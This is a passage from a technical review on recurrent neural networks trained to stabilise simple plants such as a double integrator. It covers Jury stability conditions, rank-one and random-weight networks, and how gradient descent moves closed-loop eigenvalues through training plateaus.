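A rank-one network can therefore give this loop any spectrum a designer might want, and every stabilising rank-one network has p < 1 and q > 0. If all three eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle, their sum is below 3, so p < 1. The product for q is then positive, because its real factors are positive and a pair of complex factors multiplies to a squared absolute value.

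### The Jury test

The stability test for quadratics in the first section extends to polynomials of any degree. Monje, Copaci and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Systems*, set out the standard method, the Jury criterion, as a list of inequalities that hold exactly when the polynomial is stable. With a₂ = −(p + 2), a₁ = 2p + 1 − d and a₀ = dp − p − q, the list for the cubic is

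−d(1 − p) − q > 0,
(1 + p)(4 − d) + q > 0,
|a₀| < 1,
1 − a₀² > |a₁ − a₀a₂|.

The first inequality comes from evaluating the cubic at λ = 1. Since p < 1 in any stable loop, dividing by 1 − p turns it into d + q/(1 − p) < 0. The left side is the force the network eventually applies if the position reading stays at 1, so this force must point back towards the target. Because q is positive, d must be negative. The network therefore has to apply a force against the present reading and offset part of it in proportion to earlier readings, which amounts to damping.

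The second inequality concerns λ = −1, which corresponds to a signal that changes sign at every step. When d is negative and q is positive, it always holds for p ≥ −1, so it restricts only networks with p < −1, whose activity would grow even without input. The last inequality excludes complex pairs on or outside the unit circle and is often the hardest to meet. For example, a single recurrent unit with weight w has p = w and q = dw. With d = −0.1 and w = −0.5, it meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, which requires 0.75 > 0.85. The loop then has a complex pair of absolute value about 1.02, so the mass oscillates with growing amplitude.

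For p = 0, the network remembers exactly one past reading and the conditions become simple enough to draw. Splitting the force into a spring and a damper gives

u_t = −k y_t − q(y_t − y_{t−1}),  k = −d − q,

and the loop is stable exactly when 0 < q < 1 and 0 < k < q(1 − q). The spring can never be stiffer than ¼. With the true velocity available, the earlier condition was only that the spring gain be below the damper gain, which could itself approach 4. Acting on a velocity that is one step old costs most of the stable region.

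The Jury inequalities are useful because they describe all stabilising networks at once. For a trained network with known weights, computing the eigenvalues is easier. Monje and colleagues remark that engineers now rarely use the Jury criterion, since software finds the roots directly.

### Three controllers

Setting q = 0 removes the memory from the force, either because no reading reaches the recurrent direction (sᵀm = 0) or because the readout does not depend on it (zᵀr = 0). The cubic then factors, and its roots are the network's own eigenvalue p and the pair λ = 1 ± √d. This is position-only feedback again, which never stabilises the mass, but the motion grows much faster when d is positive than when it is negative and of the same size. With d = 0.01 the larger eigenvalue is 1.1, and its mode grows by a factor of 117 in 50 steps. With d = −0.01 the pair has absolute value 1.005, and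 the swings grow by only 28% in 50 steps, so the second policy can look almost acceptable in a short episode.

Controller 1 has d = −1/3, p = 0 and q = 8/27, so its force is

u_t = −y_t/3 + 8y_{t−1}/27.

All three roots of the cubic are at 2/3. In the terms above, the network has a damper of 8/27 and a very weak spring of 1/27. No network with p = 0 has a smaller spectral radius, because the three roots then sum to 2 and at least one must have absolute value 2/3 or more.

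Faster decay needs a negative p. Controller 2 has d = −3, p = −2 and q = 8, which turns the cubic into λ³ and puts all its roots at zero. On its own, this network is unstable. A reading of 1 followed by zeros produces the outputs −3, 8, −16, 32 and so on, which keep doubling in magnitude. In the loop, the mass's movement changes the later readings, and this cancels the growth. The table shows both controllers with the mass starting at rest at position 1 and h = 0.

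| Step | Force, controller 1 | Position, controller 1 | Force, controller 2 | Position, controller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.04 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.67 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.03 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Controller 2 brings the position, the velocity and its own memory to zero by step 4. With three zero eigenvalues, the closed loop takes three steps to reach zero, and one step passes before the network receives its first measurement. To act this quickly, controller 2 applies forces up to fifteen times as large as controller 1's. It also tolerates far less error in the plant model.

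Controller 2 has the same d, p and q as the two-unit network from the first section, which has a rank-one W, when that network's gains are k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2. A rank-one network reproduces full-state feedback when a₀ = 0, which puts one root of the cubic at zero, and the equivalent gains are k₁ = p − d and k₂ = −p. Ger and Barak summarise their trained networks by fitting such a pair of gains to the observed forces, and note that the match is exact only while the third eigenvalue is negligible. Controller 1, with three equal eigenvalues, has no equivalent pair of gains.

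Some controllers need an unstable network, as Goswami and Chatterjee explain for an inverted pendulum on a cart in *Balancing a Stick with Eyes Shut* (2023). If the controller measures only the cart's position, no stable and proper controller can keep the pendulum upright ("proper" rules out controllers that differentiate their input). They avoid this restriction by adding a second compensator in a parallel feedforward path. For the double integrator, the network can be either stable or unstable, since controller 1 already works. But a rank-one network that is stable on its own has p > −1, so the three roots sum to more than 1 and the spectral radius exceeds 1/3.

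A simpler test can fail a stable controller. According to *Constrained polynomial roots and a modulated approach to Schur stability* (2025), a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 is stable if the absolute values of its other coefficients sum to less than 1. Controller 2 passes with a sum of zero, but controller 1 fails with a sum of 3.6 even though it is comfortably stable. The paper handles such cases by substituting the recursion into itself and testing the new coefficients. For controller 1, the sum first rises to 7 and takes fourteen substitutions to fall below 1.

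### Higher rank and random weights

If W has rank k, it can be written as RSᵀ, where R and S have k columns each. The hidden state then stays in the span of m and the columns of R, and the network's transfer function becomes

H(λ) = zᵀm + zᵀR(λI − SᵀR)⁻¹Sᵀm.

The k×k matrix SᵀR takes the place of p. For a plant with n states, the loop has n + k eigenvalues that can be nonzero, and the other N − k are zero. A plant with more states generally needs more memory. By the rule for dynamic controllers in the previous section, rank n − 1 is enough to place all the eigenvalues that can be nonzero.

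For a full W no finite set of overlaps is enough in general, but a series still organises them. Outside the spectral radius of W, expanding the inverse in H turns the double integrator's characteristic equation into

(λ − 1)² = θ₀ + θ₁/λ + θ₂/λ² + …,  θ_k = zᵀWᵏm.

The overlaps θ_k are the weights on past readings from the first section, with θ₀ = d. Ger and Barak call the equation self-consistent because λ appears on both sides. In the rank-one case, θ_k = q p^{k−1}, the series sums to q/(λ − p), and the equation reduces to the earlier cubic.

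Schuessler, Dubreuil and colleagues developed this series in *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure* (2019) for networks whose readout feeds straight back into the input, with no plant in between. Their recurrent matrix is W + mzᵀ, and the left side of their equation is λ instead of (λ − 1)². The right side is identical, so their results on the overlaps also apply to a network that controls a mass.

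In this model, W has independent Gaussian entries with variance g²/N. For large N, its eigenvalues fill a disk of radius g around the origin, called the bulk. Adding a rank-one matrix leaves the bulk essentially unchanged but can produce a few eigenvalues outside it, called outliers. If m and z are independent of W, multiplying m by W once removes any alignment with z, so every θ_k with k ≥ 1 tends to zero as the network grows. Without a plant, this leaves one outlier at zᵀm.

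For the double integrator it leaves (λ − 1)² = d. A large random network with an untrained readout therefore controls the mass no better than a plain gain d, no matter how many units it has or how rich its activity looks. In a finite network the overlaps are not exactly zero. With Ger and Barak's initial settings, 100 units and g = 0.1, d typically has magnitude 0.1 and θ₁ has magnitude 0.01. The conditions for p = 0 then suggest that only one or two random draws in a hundred are stable by chance, and those only barely.

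To gain memory, the readout must correlate with W. Schuessler and colleagues construct such readouts by adding a multiple of Wm to a multiple of m. If the entries of m have variance 1, the readout

z = (1/N)(−m/3 + (8/27)Wm/g²)

gives θ₀ = −1/3, θ₁ = 8/27 and, on average, zero for all later overlaps. These are the numbers of controller 1. A network whose recurrent weights are random and never change can thus stabilise the mass through its readout alone, provided that g < 1 and N is large. The errors in the overlaps shrink only as 1/√N, and they must stay well below controller 1's spring of 1/27, or the mass may run away.

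The form of the correlation also matters. Schuessler and colleagues also consider overlaps that decay exponentially, θ_k = θ₀bᵏ, which produce a single outlier at θ₀ + b when there is no plant. As a controller, this network has d = θ₀, p = b and q = θ₀b, the same values as a single recurrent unit, so it cannot stabilise the double integrator. A correlated rank-one term may even produce no outlier. In *Local connectivity balance shapes population dynamics in random recurrent networks*, Takasu, Gast and Kennedy (2026) subtract from every weight a fraction of the average weight entering the same unit. This term is built from the random matrix, but they prove that no eigenvalue leaves the bulk.

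Feedback of ordinary strength does not shrink the bulk either. Two rank-one blocks in the joint matrix couple the double integrator to the network, so for large N the bulk of W remains in the spectrum of P. With g > 1, the loop is then unstable wherever the outliers lie. The determinant rule from the previous section is much weaker here, since for a large random W it rules out only g above about 1.65.

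*On the synaptic matrix eigenvalues of sparsely connected neural networks* (2026) reports that, in continuous time, activity becomes irregular and involves many dimensions if the bulk crosses the stability line, whereas an outlier that crosses produces coherent activity, such as a global oscillation. A stable outlier can still dominate the behaviour if its mode decays slowly. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) uses the outlier to measure a network's effective time scale. They tested one task on four networks of 2,500 units that shared a low-rank part but had separately drawn random parts.

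### Networks that feed back their own output

The bulk and the outliers both appear in an earlier theory of trained nonlinear networks. In *Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rivkind and Barak (2015) studied networks that learn to hold their output at a chosen value A. The recurrent weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the readout. The readout feeds back into the network, with no separate plant in the loop. The network runs in continuous time, so stable eigenvalues have negative real parts.

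During training, the feedback loop is cut and the target value A is fed into the network in place of its output. Once the activity settles into a steady state, linear regression finds a readout that produces A from that state. Reconnecting the readout therefore gives a network with a steady state at A, but a small error may still grow. Rivkind and Barak test for this using the open-loop gain, which is the change in the readout per unit change in the injected value. For a single target, the reconnected network is stable exactly when the gain for constant signals is below 1.

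Linearising the network around the target gives a disk of eigenvalues with radius ρ, where ρ² is g² times the average squared slope of the activation function. For a single target, one further eigenvalue, λ_out, sets how fast the output recovers from a disturbance. The eigenvalues in the disk cancel almost completely out of the output, and the cancellation becomes more accurate as N grows. The output can therefore settle much faster than the network's internal activity. As ρ approaches 1, the internal settling time diverges, but the output's settling time stays finite.

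Rivkind and Barak require ρ < 1 because the training procedure needs the network to settle when the loop is cut open. Controller 2 violates the corresponding condition and still works, because it has only one unstable eigenvalue and the feedback can move it. An unstable bulk contains many unstable eigenvalues. Rivkind and Barak acknowledge that closing the loop could in principle move all N eigenvalues, but with their readouts it moves only as many as there are targets. Schuessler and colleagues calculate that the rank-one term must grow exponentially with the number of outliers it creates.

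The sign of λ_out depends on the shape of the activation function. For tanh it is always negative, so every single target is stable. For a rectified linear function that stays at zero up to a positive threshold and then rises with slope 1, it is always positive, and training by this method fails. The sign differs because the readout is scaled to the activity at the target, while the growth of an error depends on the slope there. A thresholded unit that is active at input x has slope 1 but an output smaller than x, so a small change in input changes the output by a larger fraction than the input. Tanh flattens out, so its output changes by a smaller fraction than its input.

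With several targets, a constant-signal gain below 1 no longer guarantees stability. Rivkind and Barak trained a tanh network with g = 1 to hold the values 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Around 0.5, the spectrum contains an unstable pair of complex eigenvalues, so the output oscillates with growing amplitude even without a mass or other plant in the loop. With the same targets and g = 0.9, the network is stable around both 0.5 and 1.5, but it still resonates at one frequency when its output is near 0.5, though not when it is near 1.5.

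## How training moves the eigenvalues of the loop

Weights that stabilise the double integrator are easy to write down, but training starts from random weights, which almost always give an unstable loop. To stabilise the loop, training must move the largest eigenvalues of the joint matrix P inside the unit circle. Ger and Barak tracked the eigenvalues during training in their 2025 experiments and found that this crossing ends a long plateau in the loss.

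### One network, two kinds of training

Ger and Barak gave two 100-unit tanh networks the same random starting weights. They trained both by stochastic gradient descent on batches of 100 episodes, with a learning rate of 0.01 and gradients clipped to a maximum norm of 1. The closed-loop network's loss was the average of squared position plus squared velocity over each 50-step episode. The open-loop student's loss was the mean squared difference between its outputs on white noise and those of the trained teacher. They also measured how well the student controlled the mass as it trained, which they call its test loss.

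The closed-loop network's loss falls quickly, stays almost flat for a long stretch and then falls again. The student's test loss falls in much the same way at first, but then rises to a sharp peak before coming down, while its training loss has no such peak. Over the whole run, its training loss drops only about tenfold and its test loss drops by four orders of magnitude. The two networks end with similar feedback gains, but the paths to those gains diverge at the end of the first fast drop.

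A linear student's training loss can fall while the loop it controls remains unstable. With white noise of variance 1 as input, the training loss is the sum of the squared errors in the student's weights. Suppose the teacher is controller 1 from the previous section, with weight d = −1/3 on the present reading and q = 8/27 on the last one, and the student learns d first. When the student's d is correct and its q is still zero, the training loss has fallen to 44% of its initial value, but the loop has a spectral radius of 1.155, so the mass's swings grow about 1,300-fold in 50 steps. The loop becomes stable only when q exceeds 0.184, when the training loss is down to 6% of its initial value.

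In this example the student passes through the unstable region because, under white noise, every error in the weights raises the loss equally, whatever its effect on the mass. Ger and Barak explain their peak similarly. The loss does not penalise divergence late in an episode, so the student's output weights can grow before the student has the memory to support them.

### Stage 1: pushing against the position

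In their analysis, Ger and Barak make the network linear, give it rank-one recurrent weights and hold the input weights m fixed. The three numbers d, p and q from the previous section then determine the loop's eigenvalues. The recurrent weights hardly change during the first fast drop, so they set p and q to zero, leaving only the overlap d = zᵀm. This is position-only feedback again, with eigenvalues 1 ± √d, which cannot stabilise the mass.

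The loss still falls steeply, because over 50 steps a positive d raises it far more than a negative d of the same size does. Ger and Barak started many networks from different values of d, and all finished the first stage with a small negative d.

They approximate the loss by summing the growth of the dominant mode, which gives (1 − |λ|^{2(T+1)})/(1 − |λ|²) for an episode of T steps. This formula captures the asymmetry between positive and negative d, but its minimum is at d = 0. The exact loss is lowest at a slightly negative d because of a factor that the approximation drops. A mass with initial velocity v swings with an amplitude of about v/√|d|, so a very weak force lets it travel a long way before turning back. Summed over 50 steps, the exact loss is lowest near d = −0.04 and only about 4% higher at d = −0.02. At either value of d, the loss is roughly a twentieth of what it is without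 any control. As episodes get longer, growth matters more and the best d approaches zero.

### Why the recurrent weights change by low-rank matrices

Further improvement requires memory, which must come from the recurrent matrix W. A linear network affects the plant only through its weights on past readings, which are zᵀm, zᵀWm, zᵀW²m and so on. The gradient of zᵀWm with respect to W is zmᵀ, a rank-one matrix. The gradients of the later terms contain at least one factor of W, so they are small while W is small. The first updates therefore add multiples of zmᵀ to W, whatever the plant is.

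If W starts at exactly zero, its rank never exceeds two during training, because every gradient, including those for z and m, is built from vectors in the plane that the initial z and m span. A small random initial W, such as Ger and Barak's with g = 0.1, adds a weak full-rank component. In their trained networks, W has a single large eigenvalue, which supports the rank-one assumption only as an approximation. The argument from linear networks is only a guide to how tanh networks behave.

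Williams, Payeur and Lajoie (2026), in *Dynamics and Representation Structure of Local Approximations to Gradient-Based Learning*, found that random feedback local online learning restricts updates to the recurrent weights to low rank. This learning rule replaces the exact route by which errors reach those weights with a fixed random matrix, so the rank of each update can't exceed the number of outputs. A controller that outputs a single force would therefore receive only rank-one changes, all with the same output direction.

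### Stage 2: the plateau

During the plateau, q grows and the network's force comes to depend on how the position has changed. For small gains and p = 0, the dominant pair is approximately

λ ≈ 1 − q/2 ± i√k,  k = −d − q,

where k is the spring and q the damper, as before. Memory moves the pair to the left, while the spring sets its height above the real axis. The squared absolute value is about 1 + k − q, so the pair enters the unit circle when the damper becomes stronger than the spring. In terms of the two weights, q must lie between about half of |d| and |d|. The stable region near d = 0 is thus a thin wedge that a network can easily miss.

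The following values are illustrative and all have p = 0. They reproduce the sequence that Ger and Barak report.

| Point in training | d | q | Eigenvalues | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 1 | −0.02 | 0 | 1 ± 0.141i, 0 | 1.010 |
| End of stage 2 | −0.02 | 0.012 | 0.994 ± 0.090i, 0.012 | 0.998 |
| During stage 3 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.916 ± 0.230i, 0.168 | 0.944 |
| Controller 1 | −0.333 | 0.296 | 0.667 (three times) | 0.667 |

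The change in q that stabilises the loop is tiny and has only a small immediate effect on the loss. In the second row, the swings shrink by only about 9% in 50 steps. This agrees with the motion Ger and Barak observed at the end of the plateau, where the mass oscillates for a long time before it settles.

They call this stage "building a world model" because the network has to infer velocity, which is a hidden variable. The task requires less than this name suggests. One stored reading is enough to provide damping, and the analysis does not require the network to predict anything else about the plant.

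#### A loss for the long run

To find out why the plateau lasts, Ger and Barak replaced the full loss by two simpler ones, for late and early behaviour. The long-horizon loss is the squared absolute value of the dominant pair. The cubic's coefficients give the sum of its roots and the sum of their pairwise products. Eliminating the real part of the pair leaves

|λ₁|² = 1 + 2p − d − (p + 2)λ₃ + λ₃²,

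where λ₃ is the remaining real root. Without feedback through memory this root would be p. One Newton step from there gives

λ₃ ≈ p + q/((1 − p)² − d).

Substituting this into the first equation gives a long-horizon loss L∞ that depends only on the three numbers. Descending L∞ alone would move the dominant eigenvalue straight down towards the real axis, but in the training runs it spirals inwards in a zig-zag.

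#### A loss for the first three steps

The short-horizon loss L₀ measures the state at t = 3, the first time at which both d and q have had an effect. Let the mass start at position a with velocity b, and let the network's hidden state start at zero. The first reading it receives is y₁ = a + b, and the first force is d(a + b). This force changes the velocity at t = 2 and the position at t = 3. The second force is d(a + 2b) + q(a + b), which by t = 3 has changed only the velocity. The state is then

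position: (1 + d)a + (3 + d)b
velocity: (2d + q)a + (1 + 3d + q)b.

Because a and b are independent with mean zero and equal variance, the expected squared size of this state is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients:

L₀ = (1 + d)² + (3 + d)² + (2d + q)² + (1 + 3d + q)².

This loss is a poor measure of control quality. Its minimum is 2.4, at d = −1.8 and q = 4, but with p = 0 that network gives the loop a spectral radius of 1.72. Controller 2, which brings the mass to a complete stop one step later, has a loss of 8.

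#### How the two losses conflict

At the end of stage 1, with d = −0.02 and p = q = 0, the slopes of L₀ are 13.4 in d and 1.8 in q, so descent on L₀ lowers both d and q. This improves early control by strengthening the push against the position, but it also moves the dominant pair of eigenvalues up and further outside the unit circle. The slopes of L∞ are −1 in d and about −2 in q, so descent on L∞ raises both. The weaker push and added memory help stabilize the loop.

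Ger and Barak combine the two in an effective loss,

L_eff = α·L∞^T + (1 − α)·L₀,

with a weight α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the dominant eigenvalue climbs, with α = 1 it descends directly, and intermediate values give inward paths like those in the experiments. The power T makes long episodes favour stability. With α = ½ and d = −0.02, the long-horizon term pulls d upwards with a relative strength of 12 for T = 10 and 132 for T = 50, against the constant downward pull of 13.4 from L₀.

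Since α is a free parameter and t = 3 was chosen for convenience, the resemblance between these paths and the observed ones is weak evidence by itself. In a better test, Ger and Barak started networks from identical weights and varied the length of the training episodes. Short episodes raised the dominant eigenvalue and long episodes lowered it, as the effective loss predicts.

Reducing the early error also conflicted with preventing late divergence during training. When the output weights became more negative, the mass was closer to the target early in the episode but diverged later. When they became less negative, the early error rose and the late divergence shrank. The gradient of d changed sign from one epoch to the next, and the eigenvalues moved back and forth with it.

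The zig-zag depends on the step size as well as the conflict between the two terms. The conflict creates a narrow valley in the loss, and finite steps make the weights bounce between its sides. With sufficiently small steps, gradient descent would follow the slope of the terms' sum along a smooth curve. The step size matters here because the stable wedge is so thin. Since z and m both start with lengths near 1, a gradient of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.01 can change d by about 0.01 in a single update, which is half the distance between d = 0 and the value of −0.02 in the first row of the table.

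The results with Adam, an optimiser that uses running averages of past gradients, fit this account. Adam removed the oscillations and gave smooth convergence through stage 2, but it did not always remove the plateau. In some runs the plateau became shorter, or avoiding it took some tuning. Ger and Barak encountered plateaus more readily on their harder tracking task, even with Adam.

### Stage 3: a second slow mode

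Once the loop is stable, larger output weights no longer cause divergence late in the episode. The loss drops again, and the mass moves to the target quickly and without oscillating. The complex pair shrinks further in magnitude, while the third eigenvalue, negligible until now, grows towards the unit circle, from 0.012 to 0.667 in the table above, and gives the loop a second slow mode.

Descending the loss directly in the overlaps reproduced the full network's loss curve during this stage when both started from the same end point of stage 2. The agreement held for several strengths of control penalty, an added loss term on the squared force that the main experiments omit. With penalties of 0.1 and 1, the controller used less force, so the mass oscillated more and the final loss was higher. The plateau, the arrival at stabilising gains and the single large eigenvalue of W all remained. These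 penalties are substantial because the objective as printed averages the state error over the episode but sums the force term. With 50 steps, even a penalty of 0.1 weights a unit of squared force five times as heavily as a unit of squared error.

Even inside the stable region, epochs that improved performance in the first part of the episode usually worsened it in the last part. Ger and Barak also switched networks from several points in this stage to open-loop training. The networks' gains then left the closed-loop path, even though every network had started from a stable loop.

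### Tracking a target with four frequencies

In the second task, a linear network of 100 units must make a cursor follow a moving target in two dimensions. The target's motion combines sinusoids of 0.1 and 0.3 Hz along one axis and 0.2 and 0.4 Hz along the other, with new random phases in each 30-second episode. The network receives the positions of the cursor and target and sets the cursor's acceleration along each axis.

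Closed-loop training again produced plateaus separated by drops. Ger and Barak tested the network on each frequency alone and showed that it learned one more frequency at each drop, from the lowest to the highest. During the first plateau, tracking at 0.1 Hz temporarily worsened while the network learned 0.2 Hz. Both changes require the same recurrent weights, which suggests a trade-off like the one in stage 2. To prevent divergence, Ger and Barak confined the cursor's positions and velocities to the range from −10 to 10. This also limits the loss an unstable loop can produce, which weakens the parallel with the eigenvalue theory.

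The open-loop student's test loss also had a peak on this task, and the student learned the four frequencies more evenly. It converged only if its inputs came from a cursor that the teacher controlled. Training on white noise, which had worked for the double integrator, produced unstable or ineffective controllers.

#### The comparison with people

Ger and Barak's network learned higher frequencies later, and they found the same order in human data from Avraham and Mawase's *Feedback-feedforward dynamics shape de novo motor learning* (2025). Participants in that study tracked a target while the cursor's motion was mirror-reversed. For each of the four lowest frequencies, Ger and Barak found the first block of trials in which the participants' average "orthogonal gain" (how much of the hand's movement goes in the direction that the mirror reversal requires) exceeded 0.3. To compare the timing,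 they divided the block number by the total of 20 blocks and the network's learning times by the length of its training.

The comparison rests on four points per curve, a chosen threshold and a group average. Scaling each curve by its own duration also removes the absolute speed of learning. The comparison therefore shows only that slow movements are learned before fast ones, which simple physics could explain. Moving a mass sinusoidally requires a force proportional to the square of the frequency, so tracking at 0.4 Hz takes sixteen times the force needed at 0.1 Hz for the same amplitude. Any learner whose outputs grow gradually would tend to master slow movements first. The open-loop student progressed more evenly across frequencies, which suggests that feedback during training affects how the network learns, but the human data contain no equivalent comparison.

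People also start with an existing controller, whereas Ger and Barak's network starts from random weights. Yang, Cowan and Haith (2021), in *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, distinguish building a new controller from adapting an existing one and from aiming an existing one at a false target. They found that people facing a rotated or mirrored cursor built a new controller and adapted their old one at the same time. The shared order of frequencies is therefore compatible with a common bias in learning, but it does not establish that people pass through the same changes in closed-loop eigenvalues.

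Sudden transitions also occur in more realistic machines. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) describes neural controllers trained in simulation and then used on a physical robot arm. Around the 2,000th training episode, the controllers' activity changed abruptly and began to show stable rotations, and movement improved. This happened with every combination of sensory feedback tested. The paper interprets the transition as the emergence of stable closed-loop control. The timing fits that interpretation, but changes in a controller's activity do not show where the loop's eigenvalues are.

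### Descent on weights and descent on overlaps

Training adjusts the network's weights, but parts of the 2025 theory treat d, p and q as if training adjusted them directly. The same loss can lead to different paths in the two cases. In their 2026 paper, Ger and Barak derive the exact relation for a rank-one linear network under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

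Write L_zm for the derivative of the loss with respect to the overlap zᵀm, and likewise for zᵀr, sᵀm and sᵀr. By the chain rule, leaving out constant factors that depend on network size, two of the weight vectors change as

ż = −(L_zm m + L_zr r),  ṁ = −(L_zm z + L_sm s).

The product rule then gives the change in their overlap:

d(zᵀm)/dτ = −(|m|² + |z|²)L_zm − (mᵀr)L_zr − (zᵀs)L_sm,

where τ is training time. Direct descent on the overlap would give only −L_zm. Training on the weights multiplies this slope by the squared lengths of z and m, and it adds the slopes of other overlaps whenever m is correlated with r or z with s. Collecting these factors for all four overlaps gives a 4×4 matrix G, and the overlaps then follow −G times their gradient.

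The lengths and correlations in G also change during training. Four vectors have ten inner products, counting each vector's squared length. Each one's rate of change depends only on the others and the four slopes, so the ten equations form a closed system. They exactly reproduced the training of a 500-unit network trained to copy an exponential filter.

The effect of G depends on the starting weights. When all four vectors had independent entries of equal variance, the overlaps followed the same path as under direct descent, but at a different speed. An initial correlation between m and r changed the path but not the end point. When r was much longer than s, the end point changed too. In another experiment, two networks with identical initial outputs trained on the same task, but only one went through a plateau. The length of a plateau can therefore depend on the hidden geometry of the weights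 as well as the difficulty of the task.

Gradient flow also preserves the matrix zzᵀ + ssᵀ − mmᵀ − rrᵀ. Ger and Barak trained a network on one filter, then on a second, and then on the first again, and all ten inner products returned to their earlier values. Noise in the training targets broke this conservation, as did using the Adam optimizer.

The 2026 tasks have no plant, but the derivation assumes only that the loss depends on the weights through the four overlaps. This also holds for a rank-one linear controller that starts each episode with h = 0, so G, the ten equations and the conserved matrix apply to closed-loop training too. Only the four slopes change, since they must be computed from the closed-loop loss. The solutions and learning curves for the filter task do not apply, because the filter loss has different minima and never penalises an unstable plant. The theory is also not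 exact for training with large or clipped steps.

For the double integrator, the equations predict that memory can be slow to appear. Suppose z and m have length 1, r and s are short and uncorrelated with m and z respectively, and zᵀr and sᵀm are both 0.1. Then q responds to its slope at a rate of about 0.02, whereas d responds at a rate of 2. But the equations apply when training adjusts r and s, and the 2025 experiments adjusted W itself. When W is adjusted directly, zᵀWm responds at a rate of |z|²|m|² = 1, which is slower than d by only a factor of two. The slow start can therefore lengthen the plateau of a network built from r and s, but it does not explain the plateau that Ger and Barak observed.

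### Linear networks that learn to integrate

Theories of open-loop learning predict a similar order of events, but from different causes. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, trained continuous-time networks on white noise to act as leaky integrators, which add up their input while forgetting it at a rate c*. Starting from small weights, the input and output vectors first turn towards their common average, because each one's growth strengthens the other. Meanwhile, the recurrent weights grow in a rank-one direction. A single eigenvalue leaves the bulk and moves to 1 − c*, which gives the network the required memory.

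After alignment, two numbers describe the whole network: u, the common size of the input and output weights, and c, its forgetting rate. Their loss is

L(u, c) = u⁴/(2c) − 2u²/(c + c*) + 1/(2c*).

Dividing by c produces long plateaus that end abruptly. If u stays at 1 and c* approaches zero, c falls as (c₀³ − 9τ/2)^{1/3}, where c₀ is its starting value, so it changes faster and faster until it reaches the target. This happens without a plant or a trade-off between early and late control.

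The first term also tends to infinity as c falls to zero, where the network itself stops being stable. Open-loop training on long sequences therefore penalises only the network's own instability. It could not teach a student to copy controller 2, which controls the mass perfectly but whose outputs grow without limit when its input is white noise.

With large initial weights, the target eigenvalue may already lie inside the bulk of W. A very wide network can then match the filter by combining existing modes, and its recurrent weights barely change. Bordelon and colleagues call this lazy learning and prove that the edge of the bulk is its exact boundary. An oscillating filter needs a pair of complex eigenvalues to emerge. When training starts from very small weights, two real eigenvalues appear one after the other on the negative real axis, collide, and leave the axis as a complex pair. Ger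 and Barak found such a pair in W when they trained linear student networks to copy a teacher's filter. In closed-loop training, the pair that matters belongs to P and exists from stage 1 onwards, before W has changed much.

Noise inside the network changes which rank-one direction grows. In Vastola and Rajan's model (*A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, 2026), weights grow more slowly along noisier directions, so the network aligns with the least noisy one. If the noise is strong and a penalty limits the size of the weights, the best solution is to produce no output. An integrator that produces no output has a fixed error, but a controller that produces none leaves the mass drifting, and the loss grows with the length of the episode. The threshold at which zero output becomes the best solution would therefore have to be different for closed-loop training.

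Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, offer another reason why a network might learn to react to the present reading before it learns to use memory. They break a discrete-time network into independent modes, each with a recurrent factor b. The influence of an input from k steps ago is scaled by bᵏ, so while b is below 1, older inputs contribute less to the gradient. The network therefore learns correlations with recent inputs faster than equally strong correlations with older ones.

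The analysis assumes that inputs at different times are uncorrelated, but in a closed loop they are correlated. With d = −0.02 and no memory, the mass takes about 45 steps to complete a swing, and successive position readings have a correlation of about 0.99. The weights d and q therefore have nearly the same immediate effect on the force. Their immediate effects differ only because of the small change between readings, which is the velocity that damping depends on.

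*Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) shows that learning can occur in stages even when the agent uses no feedback during the movement. The eigenvalues of certain matrices set the time scales of learning, and a gap between these eigenvalues makes the agent learn to reach the target before it learns to move efficiently. A plateau in a controller's loss therefore does not prove that its loop has just become stable. Showing that requires computing the eigenvalues of P before and after the loss drops, as Ger and Barak did.

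## Whether gradient descent can reach a stabilising network

Ger and Barak's networks began with unstable loops and ended with stable ones. Whether gradient descent does this reliably for other plants and networks depends on the shape of the stabilising set (all the weights that give a stable loop) and on how the training cost behaves inside and outside that set.

### A set with two pieces

Take the scalar plant x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t with y_t = x_t, and a one-unit network that acts on the previous reading. The joint matrix is [[1.5, z], [m, w]], and the quadratic test from the first section makes the loop stable exactly when

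1.5w − 1 < mz < min(−0.5(1 − w), 2.5(1 + w)).

In the plane of w and mz, the stable region is a triangle with corners at (0.5, −0.25), (−1.5, −1.25) and (−3.5, −6.25), so mz is negative in every stable loop. If m = 0, the network receives no input from the plant, and if z = 0, it applies no force. In both cases the plant keeps its eigenvalue of 1.5 and the loop is unstable.

The stabilising weights thus form two regions, one with m > 0 > z and one with m < 0 < z, and no continuous path of stable loops connects them. Averaging the weights of two stabilising controllers can also produce one that does not stabilise the plant. For example, the weights w = −1.5, m = 1.5 and z = −1.5 put both eigenvalues at zero, and so do w = −1.5, m = −1.5 and z = 1.5. Halfway between them, m and z are both zero and the plant is unstable.

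The split does not limit performance, because flipping the sign of the hidden unit moves a network from one piece to the other without changing the forces it applies. Zheng and colleagues prove that for networks with as many hidden units as the plant has states (N = n), the stabilising set has at most two pieces, and any change of hidden coordinates with a negative determinant maps one onto the other. Gradient descent can therefore search either piece. This is not guaranteed for memoryless output feedback, whose stabilising set can have a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the size of the plant.

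Zheng and colleagues also show when the split occurs. The set is connected if a network with n − 1 units can stabilise the plant, and for plants with a single input or a single output this condition is also necessary. The set is always connected if the plant is stable by itself.

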